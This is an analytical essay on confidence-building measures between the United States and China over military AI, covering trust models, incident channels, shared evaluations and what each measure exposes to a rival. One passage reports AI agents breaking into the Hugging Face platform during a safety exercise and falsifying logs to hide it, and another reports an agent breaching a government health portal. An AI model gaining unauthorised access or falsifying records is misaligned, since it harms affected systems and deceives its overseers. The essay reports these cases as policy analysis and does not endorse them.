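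Trust still matters under this rule, because a channel removes half the risk only if the other side uses it. If A expects B to answer only some of the time, A's gain shrinks in proportion, and joining is no longer worthwhile once A thinks B will answer less than 40% of the time. A can expect B to answer without believing that B means well, as long as it thinks B will usually find answering worthwhile. Fear of spying or manipulation also affects the decision by raising c.

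The value of such measures depends heavily on r, and there is some reason to think r is low. Jervis found it hard to name a single inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides, just after it began, would have preferred to return to the earlier peace. He thought that most wars come from conflicts of political interest. AI might make accidents more common, and a crisis can do great harm without becoming a war. But if r is small, only measures that expose little will pass. The Biden-Xi statement had no means of verification, so it exposed little about either government. It is evidence of a common interest, but it does not show that this interest would support a measure that exposed more.

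### What the rule leaves out

Sending a warning may increase the danger, whereas the rule assumes that it reduces it. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, an essay in War on the Rocks, describes a closed-door simulation that its author helped organise in the 2010s with American military funding. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. This alarmed the Chinese participants, who thought the carrier could now launch combat operations from a position where it was harder to attack, so in the rule's terms s was negative. A single simulation cannot show how often such misunderstandings happen, but this one shows that a reassuring intention is not enough.

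Ambiguous terms can cause the same trouble. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". He worries that each could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. If one government thinks it requires a person to approve every strike and the other thinks it requires only that someone can switch the system off, each may later accuse the other of bad faith. Rivals therefore need to agree on what their messages mean, even if they agree on little else.

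Changes in technology can also alter what a measure can be used for. Schelling warned that a satellite both sides welcomed for early warning might, a year later, help an attacker choose targets. Similarly, one side could learn to use a shared record of AI failures to find exploitable weaknesses. Both governments would then have to reconsider whether sharing the record served their interests.

The rule also assumes that the danger of a crisis only harms each side, but some states may benefit from it. Jervis argued that the fear of events getting out of control is both the main source of caution in a confrontation and the main way to put pressure on the other side. Michael Green's account of the refused call in 2023, in which Chinese officers wanted American crews to stay nervous, fits this argument. To include such a motive, the rule would also have to count the leverage a state gives up by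 joining. If B valued A's nervousness at 3 units a year, it would need a gain of 7 before it joined, and its threshold would rise from 0.8% to 1.4%.

Even a common interest can give one side power over the other. In Chicken, both states want to avoid mutual defection, so the one that convincingly threatens to let it happen can extract concessions. Jervis cites Charles de Gaulle, who successfully threatened to break up the Common Market unless his partners gave way. In the invented example, B knows that A values the channel much more than B does, so B could hold out for almost all of A's surplus of 6, although 2 would cover B's shortfall. A government that seems desperate for an AI channel may concede a great deal to get it, or may walk away because the other side's demands look like extortion.

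### Whether a common interest in survival is a shared value

One might object that overlapping interests are shared values under another name, since two governments that both want to survive surely value the same thing.

Rivals do not want quite the same thing, because each wants its own survival. Suppose Washington learned that an AI accident could destroy China without harming the United States, its allies or its trade. If Washington cared about Chinese survival for its own sake, it would have the same reason as before to help prevent the accident. If it cared only about American survival, it would no longer have that reason. The overlapping-interest view requires only the second kind of concern, and L in the rule is each state's own loss. Concern for one's own survival can still be called a shared value, but nearly every government has it, including those that refuse to talk, so it cannot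 explain why some rivals adopt confidence-building measures and others do not.

The objection also treats common interests as separate from the conflict. In a later preface to *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling recalled a former British defence minister who had thought the same until he read the book. The minister had always known that enemies might share some interests, but he had not understood that a conflict could itself be non-zero-sum, meaning that both sides could lose by the way they fought it. *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) described even war as non-zero-sum. The United States and China have a reason to warn each other about runaway AI agents partly because they are rivals and either might mistake an accident for an attack.

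Still, the objection is partly right, because governments don't always want to avoid war. Schelling made an exception for a government that had already decided to attack. A leader who cared more about a cause than about his country's losses might also put L too low for any measure to be worth joining. Political values partly determine what a government counts as a loss, as China's concern for party security shows.

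Political change may also affect how far cooperation can go. In 1991, Jervis observed that arms control had made unprecedented progress just as the Soviet system was liberalising. He doubted that this was an accident, and thought internal change had done more than technical ingenuity or shifts in the balance of power. This is evidence against the view that rivals need only overlapping interests. But it concerns arms control, which generally exposes a state to greater losses from cheating than confidence-building measures do. The hotline, which carried much less risk, was set up more than twenty years earlier, when the American and Soviet systems were still far apart.

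## The view that trust is a result of the measures

Jervis thought that arms control advanced so quickly at the end of the Cold War because the Soviet system was changing. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd examines how American observers learned of the change. He argues that Mikhail Gorbachev reassured them by acting in ways that an expansionist leader would not have. Gorbachev took a series of dramatic steps to disengage from Europe, many of them unilateral, and in Kydd's account trust followed, until even very suspicious observers stopped fearing the Soviet Union.

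If the same holds for confidence-building measures, small ones can produce the beliefs that other writers treat as preconditions. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that a long run of small concessions could do this. Kydd argues that some concessions work because they reveal what kind of state is making them. The political scientist Emanuel Adler emphasised experts who brought shared ideas about nuclear risk into their governments.

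### Concessions without a bargain

Osgood set out his plan, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government first announces that it will try to reduce tension through a series of small concessions. It makes each one on schedule and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. It continues for a while even if the rival does nothing. No concession is large enough to endanger the government's defence, and if the rival takes advantage of one, the government resists that move and then returns to the plan.

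A government that expects hostility can dismiss one friendly act as a trick, but ten are harder to dismiss if its rival announced them in advance and then carried them out. Jervis and Osgood both favoured small steps, but Osgood asked one side to keep taking them at first even if the other did not reciprocate.

For example, a government might promise to publish a report every three months on a failure of one of its military AI systems. Its rival could respond with something different, such as advance notice of trials of autonomous ships. But even a hostile rival can make small friendly gestures without giving up much. Osgood's rules do not specify how far a given gesture should change a government's view of its rival, and Kydd's model addresses that question.

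### What a concession reveals

Kydd defines trust as a state's belief that its rival would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. Because this belief is about the rival, a state can trust a measure that exposes very little without trusting the rival at all.

Suppose a state that only wants security assigns illustrative values of 3 to mutual cooperation, 2 to exploiting its rival, 1 to mutual hostility and 0 to being exploited. It expects a trustworthy rival to cooperate and an untrustworthy one to refuse, and it thinks its rival is trustworthy with probability p. The expected value of cooperating is then 3p, and that of refusing is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Cooperating is at least as good as refusing when p is one half or more.

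If p starts at 0.4, the state will refuse to cooperate, even though its rival may be just as peaceful. Suppose the rival then makes a concession that trustworthy states make 90% of the time and others make 30% of the time. Of 100 such rivals, 40 would be trustworthy, and 36 of those and 18 of the other 60 would make the concession. The state should now put the chance that its rival is trustworthy at 36 in 54, or about 0.67, and cooperate. If the rival had not made the concession, the estimate would have fallen to 4 in 46, or about 0.09. Even a warm statement would leave the estimate at 0.4 if both kinds of state make such statements equally often.

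The concession is informative because untrustworthy states are less willing to make it than trustworthy ones. If a step is equally burdensome for both kinds of state, and both take it equally often, observers can't use it to tell them apart, however large the burden.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model as a game with two rounds, which can be used to work out how large the first step should be. The stakes in the first round are a fraction α of those in the second. A hostile state values the outcomes as above, except that it values exploitation at 3 and mutual cooperation at 2. Each side thinks the other is trustworthy with probability t, and takes a refusal to cooperate in the first round as proof of hostility.

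A hostile state that pretends to be friendly in the first round loses α, whatever the other side does. It then has a chance t of exploiting a trusting state in the second round, which is worth 2 more than mutual hostility. Pretending therefore leaves it worse off if α is greater than 2t. A trustworthy state that cooperates in the first round gains α + 2 if the other is also trustworthy and loses α if it is not. When t is below one half, a trustworthy state will cooperate if α is less than 2t ÷ (1 − 2t).

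With t at 0.2, the first step has to be between 40% and 67% as important as what follows. States that only pretend to seek security would also take a smaller step, and a larger one would deter the states it is meant to identify. With t at 0.1, the range is 20% to 25%. Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", and in the model a suitable step always exists. But the range gets very narrow as trust falls, and no foreign ministry can measure its rival's suspicion to within a few percentage points.

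Yoder and Haynes also tested the game in a laboratory with human players. As the model predicts, players with benign preferences were best at recognising each other when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than they should have, and even the clearest signals left them quite uncertain. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, contrary to Kydd's claim. Governments may behave differently from laboratory players, but officials responsible for a country's defence seem unlikely to be quicker to trust.

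Even within the theory, concessions lead to trust only if both states really are security seekers. If one is not, a well-chosen measure will tend to reveal that, and the other state will be right to trust it less.

### Which AI steps would tell a rival something

Agreeing to let outsiders test a model should be some evidence of a state's good intentions, because a state that has trained its models to break into its rival's networks has more to hide from testers than one that has not. But peaceful states also have trade secrets and weaknesses to protect. If these lead nearly every state to refuse, a refusal is little evidence of any state's intentions. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to a model it considered too risky to release, according to New York Times reporting cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*. The reported refusal is even weaker evidence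 of Washington's intentions, because it came from a company.

Admitting an incident can also be informative, depending on what the rival already knows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason to send a notice would be that an AI agent had gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. VOA gave two recent examples. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal this by falsifying logs, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An American notice to Beijing about either incident would now reveal almost nothing, since both are in the news. Reporting a failure that nobody outside had noticed would reveal more, because a government that wanted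 to hide its weaknesses could have kept quiet.

China may have given something up by agreeing to the 2024 Biden-Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons, even though declarations of principle usually demand little and hardly anyone argues for the opposite of this one. The negotiations took over a year, according to *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, a newspaper column in Mint. It gives two reasons to think that agreement was not a foregone conclusion. Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so talks with Washington would open a visible gap between Beijing and Moscow. But signing would have annoyed Russia whether or not China intended to keep the promise, so the signature is better evidence of how much Beijing wanted an understanding with Washington than of how it would behave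 in a crisis.

A government's domestic policy can be more revealing. Rules that slow its own AI companies set a state back whether or not its rival adopts similar ones, so a state that only wanted its rival to slow down would avoid them. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University said in News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) that many of his colleagues, especially in security and defence, see Trump's efforts to loosen restrictions on American AI as proof that safety talks are a trap to slow China down. In the model's terms, they saw a rival withhold a concession and lowered their estimate of its trustworthiness. They may have lowered it too far, because a president can dislike regulation for reasons unrelated to China.

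### The circle in the workshop's argument

The 2023 workshop produced a version of the view that measures create trust. Shoker and colleagues said that a hotline may need common beliefs about risk and a belief that CBMs prevent escalation, and they suggested that other measures could supply both. Collaborative red teaming, tabletop exercises and incident sharing would provide data for assessing the risks and reinforce the idea that CBMs do not undermine any one state's security.

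The workshop expected such measures to build trust but did not test whether they do. If American and Chinese testers watched the same model give usable advice on making a pathogen, they would not have to take each other's word that it can. Officials who had taken part in an exercise without any secrets leaking might also worry less about the next one. But two governments can draw different conclusions from the same data. The same test might convince one government that the technology is dangerous and the other that its own country is falling behind.

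Later in the proceedings, Shoker and colleagues remark that "in low trust environments, even simulation exercises can be difficult to organize". If exercises meant to create trust cannot take place without it, the rivals who most need them will never hold them.

The reasoning is circular only if every measure needs as much trust as it creates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rivals will hold expert talks if trust is at least 0.3, a tabletop exercise at 0.5 and a joint model test at 0.7. Two governments at 0.4 cannot start with the exercise, but they can start with talks, and if the talks raise trust to 0.5, they can go on to the exercise. The Helsinki measures, which grew from voluntary notices into on-site inspections, at least show that states can start with less demanding measures. This approach works only if the rivals already have enough trust for the least demanding measure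 and that measure raises trust enough for the next.

These two conditions conflict. The steps that suspicious governments will accept mostly reveal little, and a hostile government can usually take them as easily as a peaceful one. For example, the workshop's least revealing suggestions include publishing a state's procedures for testing and approving military AI. A state could reveal less by naming the officials who must approve worrying capabilities, or by saying only which capabilities need extra approval. Any of these would help a rival understand who decides what, but would do less to show that the officials ever refuse approval.

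A suitable host might make the first step easier. Workshop participants named two candidates. The NATO-affiliated centre that runs Locked Shields could add foundation models to that exercise, and UNIDIR could hold a red-teaming exercise connected to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. China would presumably find the UN institute easier to accept. Participants also suggested rewarding states that accept monitoring with access to testing infrastructure and shared data, but they doubted that data would tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty.

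### Experts and the habit of talking

Adler's account avoids this problem because it does not require governments to prove anything to each other at the start. His 1992 article, "The Emergence of Cooperation", traces the idea of nuclear arms control to a network of American strategists and scientists in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Some of them advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and the network's ideas also reached Soviet scientists through unofficial meetings. Officials on both sides eventually negotiated with a partly shared understanding of what made nuclear forces dangerous.

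If Adler is right, the experts' meetings helped create the perception of a common interest, and later agreements depended on that perception. This complicates the view that rivals need only overlapping interests. Both superpowers may always have had an interest in making a first strike less attractive, but someone had to recognize that interest and persuade people in power of it.

Track 2 dialogues on AI could play a similar role. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Concordia AI, which tracks such talks, counts twelve between China and the West. One, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has met since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits these meetings with helping to lay the groundwork for the governments' own talks in Geneva in May 2024.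 That is plausible, but the experts' influence is hard to separate from that of Biden and Xi, who had launched the official dialogue at their summit the previous November. The Geneva meeting also produced little beyond identifying some areas of risk that needed further work, and more than two years passed before the governments arranged another round.

The experts seem to have found common worries more easily than they have built trust. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, told Brookings (2026) that "mutual anxiety" about AI's effects on their security seems to unite the two countries. Participants quoted by News Times called such meetings vibrant and said they had produced ideas such as an emergency hotline and common tests for whether a model can help synthesise biological hazards. But Jiang's sceptical colleagues come from the security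 and defence community, whose support a military channel would need.

Working out ideas together also differs from delivering them. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe an unofficial trip to China that spring to discuss how people might lose control of AI. They listened carefully to their counterparts but went, in their words, to make "the American case". A Chinese scholar who repeats that case at home may sound like a messenger for Washington, which would make Adler's route harder to follow.

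Other proposals rely more on routine than on changing minds. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, calls for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, would begin with a working group on one or two manageable subjects.

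Regular meetings can teach officials whom to call, what the other side's terms mean and how long it takes to get an answer. A duty officer who knows these things might recognise a genuine warning even if he still distrusted the government behind it. Attendance alone proves little about a state's intentions, since hostile governments also send delegations. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects talks to come before trust. He told The Straits Times, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the September 2026 meeting was a success because both sides had promised to keep talking, and that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

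A habit can also reinforce distrust. Kimmel writes that some past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances", and that China suspended several dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. He also recalls the 2015 agreement not to support hacking to steal trade secrets, which was short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on each side's "intent". When a promise like that fails, each government can take it as evidence that the other never meant to keep it.

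Even the choice of delegates can become a signal. Rush Doshi, who led the American side in negotiating the first official AI dialogue, complained in Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* that Beijing had put its foreign ministry in charge instead of a technical body. He thought a serious government would have had the people who knew the technology best in leading roles. A cautious government might have made the same choice as Beijing, because technical experts could reveal more. Former officials in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) recommend the talks to Washington partly because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see that as a reason to keep their engineers out of the talks.

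## The view that the measures weaken the states that join them

Some former American officials recommend AI talks with China partly because the talks would help Washington see Chinese weaknesses. Sceptics of confidence-building measures take such remarks seriously, arguing that a rival will use whatever a measure lets it see. They also doubt that hostile states can agree on anything important, and they fear that a government attached to a diplomatic process will stop watching its rival carefully. Most of them were writing about arms control, so part of their case does not apply to measures that limit nobody's weapons, but the worry about exposure applies better than the rest.

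### Agreements that come when nobody needs them

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked because it cannot work. Under what he called the arms control paradox, the more two states want to fight, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons, while the states that could agree on limits don't need them. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, applies this argument to China and Russia in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He points out that the United States neither wants nor needs such agreements with Britain or France. He thinks China and Russia want to overturn the order that Americans mean by "stability".

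Jervis used the same fact about Britain to argue nearly the opposite, that enemies need reassurance and can usually arrange it. This disagreement depends on whether hostile states have reached agreements while still hostile, which the behaviour of allies cannot show. An analysis in War on the Rocks that looked beyond the American-Russian relationship concluded that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

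Gray's paradox also applies less strongly to a hotline than to a cut in missiles. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, notes that most writers expect CBMs to be possible under less favourable conditions than a settlement requires. The causes of a conflict can remain, as long as the reasons to cooperate become strong enough to support minor steps. She quotes two Israeli researchers, Ariel Levite and Emily Landau, who thought that CBMs had always begun amid deep distrust.

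Even if hostile states can adopt CBMs, the measures may not do much. Marie-France Desjardins (2004) argued in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, which first appeared in the 1990s, that diplomats had oversold the idea. In her view, CBMs take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security, can fail just as easily, and achieve less. Fisher reports that Desjardins also criticised specialists for relabelling all sorts of contacts between states as CBMs and treating the longer list as progress in building confidence. Desjardins feared that states would develop the process at the expense of their security.

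Her criticism applies to some AI proposals. Advocates often say that a measure will "build trust" without saying which belief it should change or why a suspicious official would change it. Kydd's model of reassurance does explain how a measure can change beliefs, but it implies that a step hostile states take as often as peaceful ones should not change anyone's mind.

The European record does not refute her either. According to Fisher, nobody has clearly established that CBMs caused the improvement in East-West relations. They may have changed how each side saw the other, helped a change already under way, or made no difference. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building in the Cold War* (2024) found little indication that the measures gave participants confidence in one another's benign intent. Military exercises remained a source of conflict between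 NATO and the Soviet Union. This evidence weakens the case that CBMs produce trust, but does less to weaken the more modest hope that an announced exercise will cause less alarm than a surprise one.

### What transparency gives an attacker

Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating the result that arming would produce. People usually say that rivals don't do this because each fears the other will cheat, but a state can show that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states often refuse inspections because inspectors would see other things as well.

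In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Under a deal, the first state receives a reward for not arming and loses it if the second finds out that it has cheated. If one leaves out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the reward, G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The first λ on the left appears because a finished weapon is visible at once in the model, so the cheat also loses the reward if the effort succeeds.

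Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The right side is then 8 and the left side is 2 + 18τ, so monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts. Spies and satellites might catch a fifth. Inspectors could make up the difference, but they would also learn which bases are badly defended. If inspections that catch a quarter of attempts reveal enough to make an attack attractive, no level of inspection would work, because any level that satisfies the monitoring state endangers the other. If an attack becomes attractive only when inspections catch half, a detection rate between a third and a half can support a deal.

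In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always find a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, if monitoring does not make the monitored state less secure. Coe and Vaynman therefore treat the trade-off between transparency and security as the main obstacle to arms control. They found it in three sets of cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count.

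The trade-off gets worse when the forbidden item is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors then have to search more thoroughly. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons for this reason. AI has the same problem because a model is a set of files that can run in any large data centre, and the same model can write software for a bank or an army.

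The trade-off also depends on what else inspectors could learn. A country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, has less to lose from inspection than one that keeps most things secret and whose army runs the sites. American AI companies are private, which helps, but their secrets are commercially valuable and may be militarily valuable too.

Confidence-building measures avoid part of this problem. They don't limit weapons, so they don't require monitoring to detect secret arming, and states can reveal as little as they like. But a measure designed to reveal nothing useful to an attacker may also reveal too little to reassure a worried rival.

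### Talks that mislead or delay

Trachtenberg's main example of a harmful agreement is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers gave up nationwide missile defences. He writes that American officials believed the Soviet Union had accepted mutual vulnerability and would have less reason to build large offensive forces. In his account, Moscow wanted to limit a technology in which it lagged, and its largest build-up of missiles aimed at American forces came after the treaty.

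*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) draws a different lesson from the same treaty. Governments have used arms control to seek disarmament, stability and advantage, often at the same time, and the Nixon administration combined these purposes when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman also cite research showing that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead. If both governments sought an advantage, the Soviet Union's desire for one does not show that the United States lost.

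The worry about false assurance is about how officials behave after they sign. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Trachtenberg is a vice president, argues that people who expect the process itself to improve relations will put the process first. It says Washington then becomes reluctant to call out violations while continuing to comply with the agreement.

An AI incident channel could give false assurance even if neither state broke a promise. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will have a serious AI incident in a given quarter, and that the rival would report 90% of such incidents. After a quarter without a notice, it should put the chance of a hidden incident at 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2%. If the rival in fact reports only 30% of incidents, the chance is 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or about 15%. A government that relied on the first number might cut back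 its own monitoring too far. It can protect itself by checking how many of the incidents it discovers independently were also reported on the channel.

Delaying a rival with a CBM is harder, because a state can exchange notices and still build as fast as before. Delay becomes possible if a government holds back its companies to keep the talks going, or if the talks turn into negotiations over limits. R Street fears that such a delay would hurt American firms, while many of Jiang's colleagues in China suspect that safety talks are an American trap, so at least one of them is wrong about who would gain.

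Trachtenberg does not oppose regular communication with Moscow and Beijing, but he doubts that it will ease tensions and objects to turning it into negotiation. On whether to have a hotline, his view is fairly close to that of writers who think rivals need only an overlapping interest.

### What each AI measure would expose

Exposure varies a good deal between the measures that the 2023 workshop proposed, and a state can usually hold something back.

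| Measure | What a rival could learn | What the state or company could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| System card | How well the model performs on named tasks, and which kinds of attack worked on it | The model itself, training methods, and the exact prompts behind successful attacks |
| Incident report | An unexpected ability or an unrepaired flaw, and how well the sender detects such things | The company's name, the affected network, and technical details until the flaw is repaired |
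| Shared evaluation | The model's scores, what the sender's experts consider dangerous, and ways to draw out a model's best performance | Test questions, prompting techniques, and subjects close to weapons |
| Refusal dataset | Which requests the developer has prepared for, and which it has overlooked | The most specific requests |
| Access for testers | How the model answers questions of the rival's choosing, with answers it can keep | The model's internal files and reasoning, and more than a fixed number of answers |

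Sharing system cards gives a rival little new information where companies already publish them. The rival would learn more from a card for a military or unreleased model.

Coe and Vaynman warn that even voluntary reports may allow a rival to infer what a state has not disclosed. Suppose Washington tells Beijing, two hours after the event, that an American AI agent entered a Chinese network through a certain flaw. Chinese officials learn about the flaw. They also learn roughly how long American companies take to notice that an agent is misbehaving, which would be useful to anyone planning to tamper with one.

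Refusal datasets can help attackers, although they look safer because they contain dangerous requests but not dangerous answers. A rival could use one to make its own models refuse more reliably, which would be good for everybody, but a question written by a weapons expert can also show a reader which step is difficult. An attacker who finds hundreds of requests about breaking into banks and none about water systems also has a good idea of what to try next.

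Giving a rival's testers access to a model exposes the most. The rival chooses the questions, and the model's answers may be useful as training data. A joint exercise can also require access to the computers that run the tests, which a dishonest participant might compromise.

### Which safety research rivals could share

The same concerns apply to joint research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for areas that rivals could work on at acceptable risk. They assessed each area against four dangers:

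- Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than oneself.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. A joint study of AI cyberattacks, for example, might require details of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a malicious partner an opening to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas less challenging than the rest. One is research on verification, or methods for confirming a claim about an AI system. Confirming that a company trained a model on a particular dataset, for example, reveals less than finding out what the company trained it on. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states could photograph one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still carries risks. Inspectors in a data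 centre may notice how its security works, and a partner who helps build a checking tool could leave itself a way to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

The other is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's files from theft. The parties mostly write down what all of them already know, so they reveal little to each other. But governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour themselves, and politics can make the science worse.

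Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous models, though each party could more easily see what the others were doing on it. Evaluations are risky mainly when they concern weapons or cyberattacks. Rivals could test models for false or biased content without revealing much.

Bucknall and colleagues based these judgements on reasoning and examples, not measurements. They left the benefits of each area for later work and did not advise against the riskier ones. The workshop hoped that shared evaluations and joint red teaming would help produce common beliefs about risk, but on these ratings both look harder than agreed incident definitions and watermarking.

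### Whether safety can be separated from performance

The workshop also used its claim that safety and performance are separate streams of research as a general reply to fears about exposure. Shoker and colleagues supported the claim by pointing out that models can become more capable with little change in their safety.

A state worried about exposure needs to know whether a rival could adopt its safety work without also improving the performance of the rival's models. The evidence that performance can improve without safety does not settle this.

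States can sometimes share safety technology without giving a rival an advantage. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides clearly benefited from preventing accidents and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A tool that detects watermarks may be similar, since it reveals little about how to build a better model.

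Other safety techniques do make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. They also mention the instruction to "think step by step", which helps testers find the limits of what a model can do. It improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models. Anyone who shared the instruction as a testing method would also have shared a way to get better answers.

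Tests for dangerous abilities create a further problem, because they also measure progress towards those abilities. A military laboratory that wants a model able to break into power stations might train ten versions and, without a good test, have to guess which came closest. With a rival's set of 200 graded tasks, it could see that one version solves 31 and another 24, keep the better one and try again. If a computer can grade the tasks, the laboratory could train the model directly on its score. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluations are unlikely to advance AI capabilities directly, but recognise that a test can guide a developer who wants the dangerous ability.

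A shared test would help a rival more if the rival could not easily have written it itself. A government with skilled hackers can write its own hacking tests, but a test that draws on rare knowledge of pathogens would save it more work and probably should not be shared.

### Why the leader and the follower lose different things

The rule for deciding whether to join included an exposure cost, c, and the example gave both parties the same value for it. In practice, the state that is ahead in AI and the state that is behind have different things to protect.

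The leader mostly fears that its rival will catch up. The United States complained of this in September 2026 over distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The technique is common and can be legitimate. But *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of using it to extract restricted capabilities from American models. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

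CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that Chinese companies' campaigns to copy American models "threaten to close the gap" with American companies, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The Straits Times reported that China called the accusation "groundless". The agencies making the accusation belong to one of the two rivals, and the practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk admitted in court to training xAI's models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models*.

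Even if answers alone can help a rival catch up, letting Chinese testers question an American model adds exposure only where they see more than customers do. The alleged campaigns did not need a CBM, because they used subscriptions and other commercial services. A joint test could also be small. With 10,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, it would produce ten million tokens, or one hundredth of a billion. Any test of an unreleased model would add exposure, however, since customers cannot see it at all.

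The dispute could also spoil a joint test. According to Help Net Security, the agencies advise companies to vary their answers to suspected copiers, limit how deeply the model reasons, or send such users to a weaker model without telling them. A Chinese tester who had read this advice could reasonably wonder which model was answering. To reassure the tester, the company would have to switch off some of its protection against copying.

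The state that is behind in AI has less to lose from copying than the leader does, but more to lose from anything that keeps it behind. The Straits Times reports that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group told the newspaper that China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, because the United States hopes to widen its lead.

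Export controls give this suspicion a solid basis. Bucknall and colleagues describe American controls on advanced semiconductors as explicitly designed to safeguard an American advantage in AI. Washington tightened restrictions again in November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, though China still promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. An official in Beijing could easily conclude that Washington wants both to cooperate on safety and to hold China back, and that information China shares for safety will be used to hold it back.

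This makes verification look less safe for China than it does in Bucknall and colleagues' general assessment. One of their examples is checking how much computing power a developer has used. If a Chinese company accepted such a check, American officials might learn which chips it owned and where US export controls were failing. An American company that accepted the same check would probably reveal less that Beijing could act on. Washington might think the offer was fair because the obligations were identical, while Beijing could see it as espionage.

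### Designs that expose less

States can share some information about incidents and withhold the rest. Shoker and colleagues note that other industries protect shared incident data by removing names, encrypting records, restricting access and giving the material to a trusted third party. They suggest a body similar to the computer emergency response teams that handle cybersecurity incidents. It could tell both governments that a certain kind of agent had escaped from its test environment without naming the company or the network. It would need staff whom both sides trusted, and its files would be an obvious target for spies.

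A detailed anonymous report may still identify its sender, because so few companies build the most advanced models. A state also gets no credit for honesty if its rival does not know who sent the report. Anonymity is therefore better suited to sharing lessons about accidents than to revealing a government's intentions.

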